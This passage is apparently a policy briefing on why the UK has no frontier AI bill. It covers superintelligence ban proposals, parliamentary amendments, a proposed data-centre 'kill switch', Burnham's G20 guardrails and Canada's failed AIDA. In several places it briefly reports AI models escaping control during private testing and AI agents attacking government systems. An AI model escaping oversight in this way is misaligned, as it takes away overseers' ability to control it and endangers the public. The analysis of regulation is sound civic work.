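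One reply to the arms-race argument is that nobody wins a race to build something they cannot control. This is persuasive to political leaders who believe control is unlikely. But a president who trusts his engineers to solve the problem will see an enormous military advantage, and a British law will do little to change his mind. Evidence about whether anyone can control such a system might therefore matter more in reaching an agreement than another country's ban.

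The bill's supporters want the British ban to lead to a treaty. The draft would require the home secretary to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, and to hold a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months. Sobel argues in LabourList that Britain is well placed to lead because it set up the first AI Security Institute and other countries then created their own. He adds in PoliticsHome that delaying talks will increase the threat. A peer in the January debate cited earlier international agreements that more than 98% of countries had ratified, and said they had made the world safer despite their flaws.

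A domestic law could help British negotiators a little, because they would be asking other countries to accept a rule that Britain already followed. The Climate Change Act 2008 is a reasonable precedent. It was the first national law to set a binding long-term target for cutting emissions, and countries such as Denmark and Sweden later passed their own climate laws. But it is hard to know how much credit Britain deserves for those laws, and the countries that matter most for AI have much more to give up.

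A treaty would need to include the United States and China. The American bill would at least use export controls to discourage development abroad, as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains, and the United States has far more power to do this than Britain. But that bill was still in committee in November, and President Trump opposes sweeping federal oversight. Burnham is seeking a narrower G20 agreement in Manchester, which is more likely to succeed because it would not require anyone to give up superintelligence.

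### A law without the ban

Ministers could adopt several of ControlAI's ideas without banning superintelligence. A register of large computing customers, inspections of AI systems and emergency orders would be useful whether or not superintelligence is close. They would fit well in a frontier bill, alongside the powers to pause particular models that the BIST Committee wants. The emergency power does not depend on the definition of superintelligence, because the home secretary would need only a reasonable belief that a precursor ability was becoming a material risk to national security.

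The best argument for a ban instead of these powers is that a minister can choose not to use them. The government might be negotiating with an AI company over a new data centre, or worrying about China, when it needed to stop a training run. A ban would make that decision in advance, and only Parliament could reverse it.

Parliament could get some of this benefit by banning only AI research that nobody has meaningfully approved. A developer could follow that rule today, and an inspector could check it from the company's records. Parliament could also pass the wider ban but delay it until the United States and China had accepted the same limits. That would give British negotiators something definite to offer, though it would protect nobody until then.

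## What can Parliament do when the government brings no bill?

Members who want an AI law can introduce their own bills, propose amendments to government bills, or press ministers through debates and questions. Peers can also refuse to agree to a government bill until ministers make concessions. Amendments have had the most effect on AI law so far, usually after ministers rewrote them.

### Private members' bills

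A private member's bill can start in four ways, some much more likely to lead to a law than others. Seven such bills became law in the session from December 2019 to spring 2021.

| Type | How it starts | Became law in 2019–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Ballot bill | The Commons draws 20 names, and the first seven normally get a full day's debate | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Ten-minute rule bill | An MP makes a short speech after question time, and one opponent can reply | None |
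| Presentation bill | An MP introduces it without a speech | None |
| Lords bill | A peer introduces it, and an MP must later take it up | None |

In the 2022–23 session, 24 private members' bills became law, the highest number for many years. Most came from the ballot, and only a few per cent of the others passed. One that did was the Ballot Secrecy Act 2023, which began in the Lords.

These figures overstate what backbenchers can achieve on their own, because departments often write small bills that they have no parliamentary time for and give them to MPs who have won a place in the ballot. An AI bill that ministers opposed would have much worse odds than 7 in 20.

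Opponents can usually block a private member's bill without winning a vote. Debate stops at 2.30pm on a Friday, and if they are still talking then, the bill goes to the back of the queue. Supporters can end the debate sooner only if at least 100 MPs vote to do so, and most MPs are in their constituencies on Fridays. A bill that nobody has debated can still advance after 2.30pm, but a single MP can stop it by shouting "object".

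In 2019 a cross-party majority of MPs got round these obstacles by taking control of the timetable. On 3 April they set aside Standing Order No. 14 and took a bill about delaying Brexit through all its Commons stages in one day, winning the final vote by 313 to 312. But that government had no majority of its own, and its party was badly split. Nothing similar seems likely on AI while Labour has a large majority.

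### Debates, questions and demands for documents

A debate puts a minister on the record, but members can seldom clearly take credit for what follows. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, led a Commons debate on AI risks on 19 November 2026 and argued that regulation had fallen behind. Eleven days later, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he would seek an international agreement through the G20, which Lake also wanted. But Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports that Burnham had just dealt with a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which he thought the attackers had used AI. The attack is a much more likely reason for him to raise the subject than a backbench debate.

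The Commons can demand government documents through a motion called a humble address, as it did in 2017 for studies of how Brexit would affect the economy. Governments generally accept that such a motion binds them. Opposition MPs could use one of the 20 opposition days to ask for whatever officials had drafted for the AI consultation that never appeared, although they would probably need some Labour votes to win.

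### How peers used the Data bill

The Data (Use and Access) Bill had no provisions on AI training when ministers introduced it in the Lords in October 2024. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer and former film director, used it to take up a complaint from musicians, writers and publishers that AI companies were training models on their work without telling them. Copyright holders cannot enforce their rights without knowing who has copied their work.

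Peers backed Kidron's amendments five times. The amendments would have made developers disclose the copyrighted works they used. Ministers were consulting at the time on a plan to let developers train on such works unless the owner opted out, and they argued that a disclosure rule should wait until they had settled the whole policy.

| Lords vote in 2025 | For | Against | What MPs did next |
|---|---|---|---|
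| 28 January | 145 | 126 | Took the amendments out in committee |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 | Rejected the new version on 14 May, by 297 to 168 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 | Rejected it on 22 May, by 195 to 124 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 | Rejected it on 3 June |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 | Rejected it on 10 June |

Kidron had to change her wording in each round, because a bill normally dies if both Houses insist on their own text and neither offers an alternative. In May MPs also rejected her amendment on grounds of financial privilege, the Commons' right to decide on public money, because enforcing the rule would have cost money. By convention, peers do not send back an amendment rejected on those grounds, but they can send a different one.

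If peers had held out, ministers would have had to begin again with a new bill, because the Parliament Act lets MPs override the Lords only on bills that start in the Commons, and this one had started in the Lords. But the bill also dealt with health records and digital identity, and most peers accept that the elected House should have the final say. The Lords gave way on 11 June, and the bill became an Act eight days later.

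Ministers had by then conceded two reports, one on the economic effects of the options in the consultation and the other on how developers use copyrighted works, including transparency, licensing and enforcement. During the exchanges ministers cut the deadline from twelve months to nine, promised a progress statement after six, and agreed to look at models trained abroad. They put all this in the Act, which made the deadlines legally binding.

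They met the deadlines. The progress statement of December 2025 showed that only about 3% of consultation respondents supported the opt-out plan. In March 2026, shortly before the full reports were due, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called for a law requiring developers to be open about their training data (SCL, *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report*, 2026).

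The government did not agree to one. It told the committee that it "no longer has a preferred option" and would not reform copyright law until it was confident of the results, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *UK Regulatory Outlook May 2026*. It offered a taskforce on labelling AI content and a review that would cover best practice on transparency. Kidron's campaign therefore probably helped to defeat the opt-out plan, but authors still had no right to find out whether a developer had trained on their books.

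### The emergency shutdown power

Alex Sobel proposed his "kill switch" as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which updates the security duties of companies that run essential services. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), Sobel complains that there is "no big red button" for a data centre that endangers the public. *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) lists his eleven co-sponsors, including the Conservative George Freeman, a former science minister.

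Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) has the full wording. The amendment, new clause 12, would not have created the power directly. It would have allowed regulations giving ministers "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. A minister could have used them only with reasonable grounds to believe three things:

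- something had compromised the security or operation of a relevant computer network
- an AI system that a data centre used or deployed had caused this or contributed to it
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey an order and hold regular drills. This would have cost money, but without drills the staff on duty might not know how to carry out a shutdown order.

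Sobel described a wider power than his clause contained. He told MPs that ministers could act on sufficient evidence that something would go wrong, and that the power would cover superintelligent AI under development. But the clause applied only once a network had been compromised, and only to AI systems available to "a substantial number" of people in Britain or to essential services. It might not have covered a model that escaped during private testing, as an OpenAI model did a month later.

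MPs never voted on the clause. When they debated the bill on 16 June 2026, they voted on three other amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). One, which would have required a strategy for reducing Britain's dependence on foreign technology, lost by 255 votes to 77. Another would have required a register of hostile foreign powers. The third concerned sharing information with countries that lack fair trials, and it lost by 246 to 162, according to Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026).

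Lord Clement-Jones took up the idea in the Lords in September. The Cabinet Office gave the government's answer on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. The spokesperson added that companies are responsible for making their products safe, and pointed to AISI's work and the cyber bill itself.

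This is a good argument against expecting a British minister to eliminate every copy of a model, but the amendment was about data centres in Britain. If an AI system running in Slough were disrupting hospitals, another copy in Virginia would be no reason to leave it on.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former AI company employees who gave evidence in October, raises a better objection. He says in TechRadar's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that switching off access in one country would "do little to protect you" from superintelligent systems built in the United States. If he is right about where the worst danger would come from, the power would help only in smaller emergencies.

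Shutting down a whole data centre would also be risky. A data centre running a dangerous AI system might also hold a hospital's records, and a minister who turned it off could cause the disruption the clause was meant to prevent. The option of shutting down a single system would therefore matter more than the power to shut down the whole building.

### What ministers added instead

The cyber bill eventually got an AI clause, after opposition members had twice suggested something similar. In February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that companies should report whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). In June another amendment would have required technical details of such incidents to be sent to AISI within 72 hours.

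Ministers tabled their own amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government understand how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with regulations and a consultation to follow. The attack on Hugging Face in the meantime probably persuaded ministers more than either earlier amendment did.

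Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and to punish those that refused to have their models tested. A developer could come under the bill because an energy company used its model. Smith also objects that ministers introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, which left Parliament very little time to examine it.

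Miller, in *Cyber security*, thinks the clause does too little. He says it lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, but leaves companies to report near misses voluntarily. His company sells AI security, so he has an interest in stricter rules. Still, when Dame Chi Onwurah asked the minister in late November for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Both critics could be right, because the clause leaves so much to later regulations that nobody can yet tell how much it will cover.

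The Crime and Policing Bill produced a similar result on chatbots. In March 2026 peers voted by 203 to 148 for another Kidron amendment, which would have made it a crime to supply a chatbot that promotes terrorism, or any chatbot without assessing that risk. According to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*, the minister, Lord Hanson, replied that the amendment would criminalise people who had no intent or knowledge and would not reach overseas companies. Overseas companies supply most of the best-known chatbots.

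The government preferred a power to change the Online Safety Act by regulations. Kidron said this "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection". Osborne Clarke's list of the AI provisions in the finished Act includes the government's power but not the offence Kidron proposed, so MPs appear to have removed the offence. Ministers have until 31 December 2026 to tell Parliament what progress they have made, unless they publish draft regulations first.

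Campaigners have had the most success on abusive images. Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative peer, introduced a private member's bill in 2024 against sexually explicit deepfakes, then pursued the idea through the Data bill. Ministers agreed to make it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 requires online platforms to take steps to keep such images off their services. It also criminalises making or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child sexual abuse images.

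### Usable law or a patchwork?

The image offences are usable because police, prosecutors and courts already exist to enforce them. A new crime can be added to almost any criminal justice bill and make sense on its own. Testing frontier models is different because somebody has to employ the testers, decide what counts as a pass and hear appeals. An amendment can create a public body, but members would have to fit its whole design into a few clauses of a bill about something else.

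Several peers tried to use amendments to the cyber bill for this purpose. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes one from Lord Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI and one from Lord Birt for a single Office for Cyber Resilience. Lord Holmes tabled 48 amendments and the government tabled 64. Ministers resisted a single regulator, and with more than a hundred amendments to consider, peers could hardly have given a new institution the attention that a select committee would give a draft bill.

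The definitions don't match either. The Crime and Policing Act refers to internet services that can produce AI-generated content, which covers chatbots. Sobel's clause covered any machine-based system that infers how to produce predictions, content or decisions. Spencer's amendment referred to "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning", and the government's clause is about agents that escape control. Each definition may suit its purpose, but a developer could need different legal advice for each one, and a new kind of system could fall outside all of them. The result is a patchwork, though a dedicated bill would also need several definitions if it covered everything from job applications to frontier models.

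Amendments probably reduce the pressure for a comprehensive bill. Each time Parliament deals with a harm separately, one fewer group campaigns for a general law, and ministers can point to what they have already done. The Cabinet Office did this when it cited the cyber bill in its answer on the kill switch.

They seem to have had less effect on the demand for a frontier bill. The BIST Committee called for one in November 2026, about a month after ministers tabled their AI clause. By then the cyber bill had been through most of its stages, and none of the provisions that MPs or critics described would let a regulator stop a dangerous training run.

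Amendments can also make a promised bill harder to write. During the copyright dispute, ministers kept insisting they needed to deal with the subject as a whole, which may be one reason their promise of a narrow AI bill turned into talk of a wider one.

Peers could still use the tactic that worked on the Data bill and amend a future government bill to require ministers to publish a draft frontier bill by a fixed date. MPs might well remove the amendment, and a deadline would not guarantee a good draft. But the government did meet the copyright deadlines that Parliament had put into law, although it missed its own date for an AI consultation.

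## How have UK governments answered the calls for a bill?

Conservative ministers accepted that Britain would probably need binding rules for the most powerful AI models one day, but chose to wait. Labour promised those rules in 2024 but had not introduced them by early December 2026. Andy Burnham, who took over as prime minister in July 2026, wants an international agreement first.

### The Conservatives choose to wait

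In a March 2023 White Paper, Rishi Sunak's government asked existing regulators to apply five principles voluntarily, and said it expected to later give them a legal duty to take account of the principles. That October, Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate, and asked how Parliament could write sensible laws for something nobody yet fully understood.

MPs wanted the November 2023 King's Speech to include an AI bill. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin calls the proposal modest, because it would mainly have put the government's own principles into law. Ministers still rejected it, so they presumably objected more to legislating than to the bill's contents.

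In its February 2024 reply to the White Paper consultation, the government kept the voluntary approach. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat peer, told PoliticsHome that the reply still did nothing about enforcement against big technology companies. He thought Britain was "just getting left behind" as other countries' standards converged under the EU's AI Act.

Officials may have made more progress on a bill than ministers admitted. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives were working on a bill to make developers' voluntary safety testing compulsory. If they were, the July 2024 election ended the work before anyone published a draft.

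### Labour's bill gets wider and then disappears

In a sentence quoted by IAPP, Labour's 2024 manifesto committed the party to "introducing binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and to banning the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Parliament passed the deepfake ban within a year as part of the Data bill, but the binding regulation needed a bill of its own.

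The King's Speech on 17 July 2024 was more cautious than the manifesto. In it, the government promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. The background notes to the speech describe the planned bills, and Taylor Wessing pointed out at the time that none of them was on AI.

Peter Kyle, the science secretary, was firmer that November, telling a Financial Times conference that he would legislate within the next year and make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In January 2025 the government promised a consultation, which it has never published.

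In February 2025 Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Two weeks later the Guardian, citing unnamed Labour sources, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. According to the newspaper, the bill was short and would have required companies to hand over large models for AISI to test.

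By June the Guardian was reporting that Kyle wanted a "comprehensive" bill instead, covering copyright as well as safety. It would come in the next parliamentary session, a delay of at least a year. The following month a minister referred in the Lords to a "more widespread AI Bill", which fits that report.

Ministers then largely stopped describing the bill. According to UK Parliament's transcript of a Joint Committee on Human Rights hearing in 2025, a witness could cite only rumours that the consultation had slipped into the new year. When an MP asked for a timetable in January 2026, Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not speculate on legislation ahead of future parliamentary sessions". Departments give this answer on every subject, but a year earlier the same government had named a season for the consultation.

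### The King's Speech of May 2026

The next session opened on 13 May 2026 with a King's Speech that included bills on digital identity, health data and police reform, but none on AI. The closest was the Regulating for Growth Bill. The Society for Computers & Law's *King's Speech 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would set up a sandbox where businesses could test AI products in real conditions under supervision.

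A sandbox helps a company that needs permission. Suppose a firm has built AI software that decides which patients a doctor should see first, but the normal rules would stop the firm from trying it in a clinic. A sandbox could let the firm try it with a few hundred patients while a regulator watched. But a frontier developer does not need anyone's permission to train or release a model. The Regulating for Growth Bill would therefore do almost nothing that the committees later asked for.

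The government also carried over the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill from the previous session. A week after the speech, an MP asked whether ministers would change that bill because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is very good at finding software flaws. A minister praised AISI for working with Anthropic before the model's release and said the government would keep the bill under review, according to Westminster Brief.

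So the plan for compulsory testing had dropped out of the legislative programme two months before Burnham took office. The table shows how the main promises turned out.

| Promise | Stated date | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules for developers of the most powerful models (manifesto, June 2024) | None | No bill |
| Ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes (manifesto, June 2024) | None | Became law in 2025 |
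| "Seek to establish" a frontier law (King's Speech, July 2024) | None | The session ended without a bill |
| Make voluntary testing agreements binding (Kyle, November 2024) | Within a year | Agreements still voluntary |
| Consult on a frontier law (January 2025) | Spring 2025 | Not published |
| Put AISI on a statutory footing (January 2025) | None | Not done, and no current commitment to do it |
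| Comprehensive bill including copyright (press reports, June 2025) | Next session | Left out of the May 2026 King's Speech |
| Manchester Compact on AI safety (Burnham, November 2026) | November 2027 | Preparations under way |

Promises with a date were kept no better than those without one. Kyle's one-year target and the spring consultation were also well within the government's control, unlike an agreement between the G20 countries.

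### Burnham's first months

AI seemed a "largely peripheral" issue for Burnham when he became prime minister, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week. LBC reported that he later told MPs others had to persuade him to give the AI minister a seat in the Cabinet, and that he was now "extremely relieved" that he had. He abolished the science department, which had promised the consultation, and moved AI strategy and AISI into the Cabinet Office, much closer to the prime minister.

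Pressure for a law grew quickly in September. AI agents had attacked government computer systems in several countries, the JCHR published its report, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. At the Labour conference, Burnham said he would put AI "centre stage" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 and develop a "new global code".

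Narayan argued at the same conference that Britain already had the law it needed. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. He said he was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

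John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can train a model lawfully in Britain if it owns or licenses the material. If it uses someone else's work without permission, the owner can sue, but the developer is unlikely to have committed a crime. Breese also describes Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the training of an image generator. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

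Copyright law is a poor substitute for a safety law. It protects authors and photographers, so a company that can afford to license its data could train a dangerous model without infringing anyone's rights. British customers can also use a model trained in Virginia. And in 2025 ministers wanted to relax the rule that Narayan later relied on, which would have removed half of his ban.

His point about infrastructure is stronger, since Britain has too little computing power to compete with the largest American projects. But the government is trying hard to change that, and if it succeeds, the shortage will be a weaker safeguard.

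### The replies to the autumn reports

The government published its response to the JCHR on 20 November 2026, six days after the two-month deadline. Ministers did not commit to a dedicated AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, and said they would keep the current framework under review, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that they also emphasised the continuing role of specialist regulators.

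This is a refusal in practice, although ministers could still change their minds after the promised review. It effectively drops the January 2025 promise on AISI without quite withdrawing it. Alex Sobel, who chairs the JCHR, had criticised such an approach when the committee published its report in September. According to TRT Haber's *İngiliz Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka yasası çağrısı*, he argued that a wait-and-see policy in such a fast-moving industry means noticing the growing risks too late.

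Ministers have until 18 January 2027 to respond to the BIST Committee's report on frontier AI, and had not done so by early December. Burnham's appearance before the Liaison Committee on 30 November is the best indication so far of how they will respond. Liam Byrne, who chairs the BIST Committee and sits on the Liaison Committee, asked the questions on AI safety.

### The hearing on 30 November

Byrne (2026) published a transcript of the exchange that evening in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He began by asking how the prime minister would protect the country from AI-enabled attacks and from AI systems that advance faster than people's ability to keep them safe. Burnham said he wanted that day to be "the start of a new conversation about AI" and quoted from a letter he had received from AISI the day before.

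In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" how far it would go, including whether AI could build better AI with no human involvement. They believed, again with high uncertainty, that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times.

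Burnham's own language was stronger than the passages he read out. His office quoted him as saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The widely quoted remark that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months" also seems to be his. The Straits Times attributed it to AISI's letter, but in Byrne's transcript Burnham says it as a comment between the two quotations. The attribution matters a little because AISI's scientists, unlike the prime minister, have tested the models.

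He also told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. International Business Times UK notes that he gave no breakdown. Some of the increase might have come from victims looking harder for signs of AI after a month of headlines about it.

Burnham then set out four principles, which 10 Downing Street calls guardrails:

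- **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks.** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham told Byrne that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs".
- **AI for good.** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

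Byrne said the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report, and the two do overlap on incident reporting and independent checks. But none of the four principles covers compensation for victims or protection for whistleblowers. Burnham also did not say who would have the power to step in when a system goes wrong, a power the BIST Committee wants a regulator to have.

Byrne also pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe, and asked whether the companies would really accept the new principles. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading labs directly, and that even they were becoming worried about the lack of guardrails. His office said he had spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sir Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier. The labs' worry is a good sign, but the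 redactions show why Byrne wanted more than that, since an independent expert does the public little good if the company can decide how much of the findings people see.

Burnham (2026) followed up the hearing with a two-page letter to the committee, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*, which his office published that evening.

### The Cabinet committee and the money

Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who can make decisions for the whole government. Burnham will chair the new one on AI, which could settle disputes between ministers, such as a business minister who wants to attract a data centre and a home secretary who worries about its security. It could also agree the policy for an AI bill. A different Cabinet committee usually decides which bills get parliamentary time, but its members would probably be reluctant to delay the prime minister's own bill.

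The government has been much quicker to fund AI security than to legislate. According to 10 Downing Street, the Budget set aside another £500 million for testing frontier models, using AI to defend against cyber attacks, and making schools, hospitals and councils more secure. The last Spending Review had provided £200 million. Downing Street did not say how much of the new money would go to AISI, but even a tenth would noticeably increase the institute's budget of roughly $80 million a year. More staff would let AISI test models faster and more thoroughly, but companies could still refuse to provide them.

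### What Burnham said about a domestic law

MPs asked Burnham whether he would introduce a dedicated AI bill. Business Quarter paraphrases his answer. He indicated that countries should establish common international principles before Britain passes further legislation. He said that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill provides ways to add new requirements, but acknowledged that it does not fully deal with the wider challenges of AI. He also accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the G20 summit in November 2027.

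He neither promised a bill nor ruled one out, and the government has no timetable for one. His admission about the cyber bill may be the most useful part of his answer, because his Cabinet Office had cited that bill in September when it rejected an emergency shutdown power.

Burnham's preferred order could cause a long delay. The BIST Committee wants an AI bill in the next session, which would probably open about six months before the G20 summit. If ministers waited for the summit before planning a bill, the first King's Speech to include it would probably come around spring 2028, and many of its duties would then need regulations. The next general election must take place by August 2029. A delay of a few months at any stage could leave the bill unfinished when Parliament dissolved, as happened to Lord Holmes's bill in 2024.

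Ministers could avoid most of this delay by drafting the bill while they negotiate. A published draft would also show other governments what Britain would require of its own developers, and Parliament could amend it if the G20 agreed on something different.

### What the Manchester Compact could achieve

Burnham hopes G20 leaders at the summit will agree to the Manchester Compact, which would be based on his four guardrails. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands the presidency to Britain. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries that want to check frontier models.

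The G20 is a sensible place to seek common standards because its members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. An agreement between them would cover models that no British law could reach. It would also save companies from preparing a different safety assessment for every country. Robert Booth of the Guardian, quoted in The Week, compared Burnham's hoped-for role with Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev.

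However, the G20 works by consensus, so any one member can weaken or block an agreement. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and WSOC-TV notes that he has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. Burnham called his principles "global guardrails" and said he was borrowing Trump's word, presumably to make them easier for Washington to accept. Technical standards, such as what an incident report should contain, probably have the best chance because a government can agree to them without slowing its own companies down.

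The G20 also has no court or inspectors, and its leaders' statements do not bind companies. If the compact required developers to report incidents within 24 hours, a London developer that took six months would be breaking the law only if Parliament had made the requirement law. Even with complete success in Manchester, Britain would still need domestic rules unless ministers were content for the compact to be voluntary.

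### Why has there been no bill?

The reason ministers give most consistently for not introducing a bill is growth. They have repeatedly told Parliament that they do not want to stifle innovation or harm competitiveness, and the Regulating for Growth Bill shows that they are serious about this. A witness told the JCHR that the government's plan for AI opportunities was ambitious about adoption but included little action on risks. Growth policy is a good explanation for the lack of a comprehensive bill, which would affect thousands of businesses. It is a weaker explanation for the lack of a frontier bill, which would cover a handful of companies, some of which now say they want regulation.

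The claim that ministers delayed the bill to please Washington depends mainly on the Guardian's unnamed sources. In public, ministers have talked about growth, existing regulators and the need to get the details right, and the government said at the time that it was still committed to legislating. But the claim fits the events well, because the reported delay came just after Britain sided with the United States in Paris, and the bill would mainly have applied to American companies. Ministers also had reason to be careful because AISI's early access to American models depends on goodwill. Washington was probably an important reason for the delay in 2025, though it is hard to say how important without the government's internal papers.

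The copyright dispute explains more of what happened next. Once ministers wanted copyright in the same bill as safety, they needed a copyright policy. They abandoned their preferred one in March 2026 and confirmed this in May in their reply to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, 2026). They therefore had no copyright policy to put into a bill for the King's Speech of 13 May. That does not explain why they abandoned the narrow bill, which could have gone ahead without copyright. If the press reports about Kyle's plan are right, the government chose to combine the two subjects.

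Changes of minister didn't help, but they only partly explain the delay. Kyle left the science department in September 2025, Liz Kendall replaced him, and less than a year later the prime minister changed and the department disappeared. A new minister may want to rethink a predecessor's plan, and civil servants lose time when their teams move. But Kyle was still in charge when the spring 2025 consultation failed to appear. Narayan has been AI minister under both prime ministers since September 2025, and so had about a year's experience of the subject by the autumn of 2026.

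Shortage of parliamentary time is the weakest of the common explanations for the lack of a bill. The first session after the 2024 election ran for almost two years, about twice the usual length. Departments always compete for time, so leaving a bill out shows that ministers preferred others. Ministers could also consult or publish a draft bill without taking up time in either House.

Ministers have a better case when they say that a frontier law is hard to design, and waiting has had some value. A bill written in 2024 would probably have focused on models about to go on sale, and could have missed escapes during testing like those of summer 2026. AISI's letter also suggests that nobody yet knows which safety techniques will work on much more capable models, so a detailed list of required techniques might soon have become useless.

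But ministers could have used the wait to work on those problems in public. The consultation they promised for spring 2025 would have asked how to identify the models the law should cover, which is among the hardest questions in designing the bill. If they had published it on time, they would have had more than a year of answers from developers, researchers and campaigners by the time Burnham told MPs that the world had reached a tipping point.

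## How have other legislatures and governments handled the same demand?

Canada's government introduced an AI bill that did not become law. Australia's government proposed mandatory rules, dropped them, and then promised stricter ones for a small group of companies. South Korea and the European Union both passed broad AI laws and had amended them by the end of July 2026.

### Canada: a bill that died in committee

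The Canadian government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as the last part of Bill C-27, which was mainly about privacy. AIDA would have required companies to assess their "high-impact" AI systems, reduce the risks of harm and bias, and notify the minister if a system was likely to cause serious harm.

The bill left ministers to define a high-impact system later in regulations, which officials expected to take about two years. Companies therefore could not tell whether the law would cover them, and MPs had to consider duties without knowing who would owe them. Critics also disliked the plan to put the new AI commissioner inside the ministry that promoted the AI industry. Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* adds that many people were surprised to find an AI law in a privacy bill, and that the government had not consulted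 industry or civil society much beforehand.

The bill passed second reading in April 2023 and went to the House of Commons industry committee. Canadian committees both hear witnesses on a bill and amend it, so the members had more direct power over the text than a British select committee would. On 26 September the innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told them the government was considering changes to the bill. Two days later they passed a motion demanding the drafts, according to a letter from the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry (2023). Champagne sent a description in October and the full text on 28 November, according to Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023).

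The amendments dealt with the main complaint by listing seven kinds of high-impact system in the bill itself, including AI used in hiring, health care and policing. This was a success for parliamentary scrutiny, because that definition was the most important one in the bill. The amendments also added duties for general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. Gowling WLG's *Bill C-27 Summary Timeline* shows that they were also meant to bring the law closer to other countries' rules.

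But it came late, as the committee had been hearing outside witnesses since the end of October. For four weeks, those witnesses had been commenting on a text that the minister planned to replace. In March 2024, three weeks after the last witnesses appeared, the Canadian Chamber of Commerce complained that MPs had heard from the big technology companies about the new AI provisions but not from Canadian businesses. The Chamber feared that AIDA would "pass without proper consultation", according to CKPGToday's *MPs to move on AI bill without testimony from Canadian companies* (2024).

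AIDA did not pass. Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments* shows that the committee began going through the clauses on 8 April 2024, stopped on 29 May, and in November agreed to leave the bill until 2025. It had started with the privacy provisions and appears never to have voted on the AI ones. On 6 January 2025 Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign as prime minister and obtained a prorogation, the formal end of a parliamentary session. Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) explains that this ended every unfinished bill.

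*The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025) describes the bill's end as part of "a historic bout of political turbulence". That is true, but the bill had already been with the committee for 20 months. If the government had published the amended text in June 2022, the bill might well have become law before the turbulence started.

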